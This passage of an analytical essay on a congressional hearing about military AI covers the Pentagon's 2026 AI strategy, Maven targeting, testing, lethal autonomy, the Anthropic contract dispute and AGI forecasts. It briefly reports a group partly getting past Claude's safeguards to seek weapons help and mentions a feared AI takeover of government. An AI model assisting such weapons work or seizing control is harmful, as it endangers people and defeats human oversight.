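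### What the Pentagon has done since

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that resembles parts of this advice. The law firm briefing *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three memoranda dated 9 January and a speech Secretary Pete Hegseth gave three days later. The strategy sets up seven "Pacesetting Projects", and the Department of War (2026) wants each to have one accountable leader, an aggressive timeline and measurable outcomes.

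These are the closest equivalent to Wang's pathfinder projects, and Stanley says they draw on Maven. Swarm Forge, which develops semi-autonomous drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry, a simulator for working out new tactics, both fit Wang's description well. GenAI.mil fits less well because its purpose is much broader than solving one military problem: it gives staff throughout the department access to leading commercial models.

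Stanley attributes the projects to seven years of experience with Maven and says contracting has sped up since the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the hearing should not be credited with any of this.

The Pentagon is turning part of Advana, its analytics system, into a War Data Platform. Advana will keep the financial and audit work, while the new platform is supposed to be the "single source of truth" for military operations and intelligence. This is close to the repository Wang wanted. Stanley gives examples of logistics and personnel data that now flow through the new platform, but he doesn't say how much of the department's data it holds or whether units still record over their drives.

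Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the new strategy as the department's third in four years and notes that it again orders the department's components to make their data centrally available. The repeated order suggests that some components have not complied and that the work is far from finished.

Stanley also reports that the CDAO has cut the time to award some contracts "from years to as little as 45 days". It uses Other Transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. The 45 days is a best case, and he gives no average. After a contract is awarded, the system still has to reach the people who need it.

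The strategy addresses Mahmoudian's worry about obsolete tools more directly. It includes what Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", intended to keep the Pentagon's models level with the newest ones. Courtney, a Navy officer writing for programme managers, points out that these managers must also comply with binding provisions in the 2026 defence act.

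GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, and the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through it. Stanley's examples include searching federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. This is mostly text work, and a commercial model can be useful for it without the military training data that Wang thought essential. Wang's claim is more plausible for tasks like finding targets in drone footage.

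Wang and Mahmoudian had both asked for broad training, but access has grown much faster than training. More than 30,000 people had received training on the platform, or roughly one for every 40 users. Some users may have learned elsewhere, and Stanley doesn't say how often a person must log in to count as a user.

### Maven at war

Stanley says that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform have supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, since February 2026. He credits them with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Maven has more than 50,000 users, a number that has quadrupled during the operation.

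His account of how Maven developed complicates Wang's view that data is the ammunition. Early models could find objects in drone video, but this was not enough while analysts still worked with PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. The larger improvement came when engineers sat with military users, studied how they made decisions and built the software around that. A central repository of labelled data would not have produced that improvement.

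Stanley's figures come from the office that runs Maven and appear in a statement to the subcommittee that oversees it. They are also hard to interpret, because he says in one place that targeting now takes seconds instead of days and in another that coordinating it takes hours instead of weeks, without explaining which steps each figure covers. His statement supports the claim that Maven made targeting faster, but he gives no numbers for mistaken strikes or civilian deaths, so readers can't judge from it whether the targets were the right ones.

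## How much caution: AI threats, safeguards and forecasts

The three witnesses agreed that the Pentagon should move faster. Kitchen mostly talked about what America's enemies might do with AI, while Wang and Mahmoudian also worried that the Pentagon's own systems would go wrong if nobody checked them properly. Kitchen's focus on enemies may explain why he was the least patient with safeguards, since checks on American software don't slow down foreign hackers.

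### The threats Kitchen named

Elissa Slotkin asked the witnesses what kept them up at night about military AI. Kitchen answered, "a simply more effective and efficient enemy". He quoted General Pershing, the commander of American forces in Europe in the First World War, as saying that logistics wins wars. He thought AI would reshape supply chains and back-office work in the near term, and admitted that this could sound innocuous. Slotkin said it didn't sound innocuous to her after what she had seen of the Russian military in Ukraine.

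This was one of Kitchen's better answers, because it didn't depend on any breakthrough. Mahmoudian's written statement describes AI that predicts when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. An army that keeps more trucks running has an advantage, and it is hard to stop an enemy from getting ordinary maintenance software. The United States can use the same tools. Wang told Matt Gaetz that transporting fuel and other supplies had been one of the largest causes of military casualties, and that autonomous vehicles could reduce those casualties.

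Wang talked more about weapons when he answered Slotkin. He described Chinese investment in drone swarms and in radar systems that jam American sensors, then said he also worried about deploying AI without proper guardrails.

Kitchen did not rank his fears consistently. In his opening statement, he called misinformation and cyberattacks the most acute risks and did not mention logistics. In his written statement, he said he expected cyberattacks to get worse because attackers could find weak points faster, hit many targets at once and adapt when defenders responded.

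Pat Fallon asked about ransomware, saying that small companies now faced ransom demands of half a million dollars or more, compared with about $50,000 a few years earlier. Kitchen replied that the war in Ukraine had been holding ransomware back, because the Russian government had redirected many of the criminal groups to attacks in Ukraine and elsewhere. He expected a surge if the war slowed down, and thought generative AI would add to it by making software developers much more productive, including "the bad guys".

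Network defenders can also use AI, and Kitchen's written statement recommends using it to detect attacks and automate responses. The size of the threat depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, but he never said which he expected.

Kitchen said that people would "undoubtedly" use synthetic media to undermine Americans' confidence in their democracy. He added in his written statement that AI can tailor false stories to each person's beliefs, which could skew elections. He gave no evidence of how many people such campaigns persuade. He also argued that people who see enough false information may stop trusting accurate sources too, an effect that doesn't depend on persuasion.

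### Who gets the technology

Andy Kim pointed out that only a few countries had managed to build nuclear weapons, and asked whether AI weapons would spread further. Wang and Kitchen both expected AI to matter as much as nuclear weapons and to be far more widely available. Wang cited Falcon 40B, a language model from the United Arab Emirates that anyone could download, but he thought the need for military data would still limit many users. Ro Khanna later asked whether some AI should require a clearance, as nuclear technology does. Wang replied that existing secrecy rules covered any model trained on classified data.

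Kitchen said that open models meant "instant proliferation" and that the most acute danger from rogue groups was probably cyberattacks. A case from 2026 partly supports him. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to help develop guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

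The group was seeking missiles, which was not the danger Kitchen had stressed. It used a commercial product that Anthropic controls, not an open model, and that control is how Anthropic found out. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no company could have blocked its requests or reported them. The case also counts a little against Wang's view, because the group found a general commercial model useful enough to keep using it.

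Kitchen proposed only general remedies for these threats. In his written statement, he called for better fact-checking, more media literacy, information sharing, international norms, and laws that promote transparency, but he didn't specify what those laws should require or which agency should enforce them.

### Managed, not solved

Kitchen's clearest statement on safeguards was his advice to Patrick Ryan that AI's difficulties have to be "managed, not solved". He said that guardrails mattered and that working carefully was part of seizing the opportunity, but he did not want guardrails to become a hurdle the government had to clear before it could begin.

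There is a good case for this view. Developers replace AI models so often that a rule written for one may not suit the next. Some faults appear only once people use a system. If a supply tool makes a bad forecast, staff can correct it the following week and learn more than they would by waiting for certainty.

The argument is much weaker for weapons, because nobody can correct a mistaken strike afterwards. Kitchen did not tell Ryan which uses could begin with partial safeguards. He would probably have accepted stricter rules for weapons, since his written statement asks for "clear boundaries for human oversight and intervention". But such boundaries are also a hurdle, because they should be settled before a system goes into use.

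### Testing every system

Wang did propose a hurdle, a standard test of whether each AI system the Pentagon buys follows the department's ethical principles. Taken literally, this conflicts with Kitchen's advice, though nobody at the hearing pointed that out. Wang's best answer to Kitchen is that testing helps adoption. He told Mike Gallagher that testing was critical to the "increased deployment" of AI, and officers are more likely to rely on a tool if they know how often it fails.

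Experience in Ukraine supports Kitchen. Wright (2026), in *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that many of the drones the American start-up Anduril sent there were prone to technical glitches, which caused setbacks and safety concerns.

It is hard to test AI against the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Slotkin called them "40,000-foot guidelines". Somebody has to decide how reliable AI must be for each use. Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe* reports one example from August 2023, when Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, said that if troops were going to ask a chatbot how to use a new battlefield technology, it had better be right 99.999% of the time.

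That standard allows one mistake in 100,000 answers. To be 95% confident that a chatbot meets it, testers would have to ask about 300,000 questions and find no mistakes. That much testing might be worthwhile for a chatbot that explains how to handle a weapon, but it would be absurd for one that summarises meetings. Wang seems to have recognised this, because his follow-up to Gaetz promised a "risk-based" framework. If low-risk tools need only light testing, his position is fairly close to Kitchen's.

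A more serious objection comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which calls it naive to think that testing before deployment can solve the problems of AI weapons, because a battlefield will always produce situations the testers did not foresee. Its example is a driverless car in San Francisco that drove into wet concrete and got stuck. It also argues that American drone strikes killed hundreds of civilians because of bad intelligence and circumstance, not because the drones misfired. A weapon that passed every technical test could still hit the wrong target if its operators had bad intelligence.

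Wang could reply that testing should continue after deployment. That works for office software, but for a weapon it means finding some faults in combat.

Public Citizen criticizes Pentagon policy and the companies that lobby for more AI spending. It quotes Wang's warning to the committee about falling behind China but does not mention Kitchen. It also opposes any increase in the Pentagon's budget for AI, arguing that a technology supposed to raise productivity should save money.

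### Governance and speed

Mahmoudian wanted governance as well as testing, by which she meant rules and procedures for a system's whole life, from collecting the data to monitoring the system in use. She cited the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had recently published. In her view, AI ethics had often been an afterthought, and systems built with good intentions had harmed the people they were supposed to help.

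Gaetz asked how ethicists would view a hypothetical in which the United States, rather than China, sent 100,000 AI robot doctors to Africa or Latin America. Mahmoudian said that the amount of oversight should depend on the risk. She said an AI can recommend a bad film without anyone checking, but humans should make lethal decisions. Gaetz thought that so much oversight would limit how widely the technology could be deployed. She replied that good governance makes it easier to expand, because an organisation can write its standards once and apply them to each new use.

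She was right that an office with an existing procedure for approving AI tools can approve the tenth one faster than the first. But her answer did not fully address Gaetz's point, because reusing a procedure does not give a person who has to review each decision any more time.

Mahmoudian's case also depends on a technical claim that Kitchen's written statement seems to contradict. She wrote that methods for explaining AI decisions, reducing bias and monitoring systems already existed but that developers weren't using them widely. Kitchen wrote that AI could reach correct answers without anyone fully understanding how, and that balancing accuracy with explanation needed more research. If he was right, a strict rule that every system must be explainable would keep some of the most capable models out of use. Mahmoudian could answer that the Pentagon shouldn't use those models for its most dangerous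 decisions.

She did not oppose moving quickly, however. When Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, asked her what risks the committee should know about, she named only one, that the United States might fall behind in military AI.

### Lethal decisions

Kitchen names four long-term challenges in his written statement. AI will produce more knowledge than people can easily check or interpret. It will reach decisions that people cannot explain. People will have to decide when to treat its answers as authoritative and when to overrule them. And lethal autonomy could remove humans from life-and-death decisions.

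He discussed these separately, but they make each other worse. If a system that is usually right and gives no reasons suggests hundreds of targets a day, the officer reviewing them will be tempted to approve them all. A human would still formally make the decision, as Mahmoudian wanted, but that would not be much of a safeguard.

Something like this may already have happened in Gaza. Public Citizen cites reports by +972, Local Call and the Guardian on The Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets. A former intelligence official told the reporters that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Maven now supports strikes on thousands of targets within weeks, so the time that American officers spend on each one matters a great deal.

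The Pentagon's policy was looser than Mahmoudian's position. Its directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials can waive the required senior review when there is an urgent military need. Nobody mentioned the directive at the hearing, so Mahmoudian did not say whether she thought it was good enough.

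Public Citizen wants the United States to renounce autonomous weapons and support a treaty against them. It argues that people do not really control a weapon if they only launch it and leave it to choose when and where to strike. But Thomas Hammes, a former Marine commander whom it quotes, thinks it makes no moral difference whether an autonomous weapon or a conventional one does the killing, and that sending people to war without the weapons to win would be unethical.

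In his written statement, Kitchen says that policies and safeguards must keep autonomous weapons within international humanitarian law, and he calls for international cooperation to prevent a loss of human control. He takes no position in the statement on whether a government should ban these weapons or what it should require before using one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The witnesses mostly discussed safeguards the government would choose for itself, but in 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over limits the company had set. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic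 until 27 February to accept such a term. It refused, and on 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk.

Anthropic sued, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the sort of danger the law was written for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

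Anthropic had won a related case in August. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a second designation that Hegseth had made under a different law, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. Her decision remained in effect after the September ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

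Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company that built a model should know a lot about how it fails, so the Pentagon has good reason to listen. But Hegseth has a reasonable point that commanders need to know in advance what their software will do. The ruling was about his legal power to exclude Claude and does not show that AI is ready for autonomous weapons.

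Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who covers national defence, criticises the new military technology companies, but her argument partly supports the Pentagon here. She told Gizmodo's Webb Wright that a private company dictating how the military uses technology was now a reality. Wright notes that the Pentagon never needed Lockheed Martin's permission to send F-22 fighters on bombing raids. Weinberger also thinks that start-ups have risen by selling a vision of automated war that remains mostly untested in combat. It can be risky for the military both to let companies decide how it fights and to believe everything they promise.

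### Musk's two claims

Gallagher and Khanna had discussed AI with Elon Musk the week before the hearing, and two of his claims came up repeatedly. One was that China was on "Team Humanity". According to Gaetz, Musk thought an AI takeover of government would threaten China's leaders as much as America's, which gave the two countries a common goal.

Gallagher was not persuaded, and said that if the Chinese Communist Party won the competition, it would probably use AI to perfect a surveillance state and export that model to other countries. Wang agreed that it would be "a stretch" to put China and the United States on the same team, and cited China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

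These are good reasons to distrust the Chinese government, but they don't refute Musk. A government that oppresses its people can still want to keep control of its AI systems. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. Kitchen did not comment on Musk's claim. His written statement calls for global norms on AI but doesn't say whether China should help write them.

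Musk had also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five to six years away, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. When Khanna asked the witnesses about this, Wang said that AGI was poorly defined, that current systems struggled even with basic maths, and that predicting dates was often a way to distract from more important questions. Kitchen called the five-year timeline "aspirational". He expected models to become steadily more capable, and noted that they sometimes turn out to have abilities nobody trained them to have. Mahmoudian said that AGI would "obviously" not arrive in five years, but she wanted research on safeguards to begin anyway.

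Kitchen's remark about unexpected abilities is a stronger argument for caution than he made it out to be. If a model can do things its developers did not plan, testing only its planned uses will miss some of its abilities. Wang was also too quick to dismiss the forecast dates. He had told Slotkin that collecting and labelling the Pentagon's data would take years, so it matters whether far more capable AI might arrive before that work is finished.

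Some forecasters now expect it even sooner than Musk did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers. Previously, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

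AI that excels at research might still be poor at other work, so it isn't quite the same as AGI. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made some modelling errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusions.

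Musk's forecast can't be judged yet, but it looks much more plausible than it did when the witnesses dismissed it. Wang's complaint about the definition still applies, and people may well disagree in 2029 about whether Musk was right.
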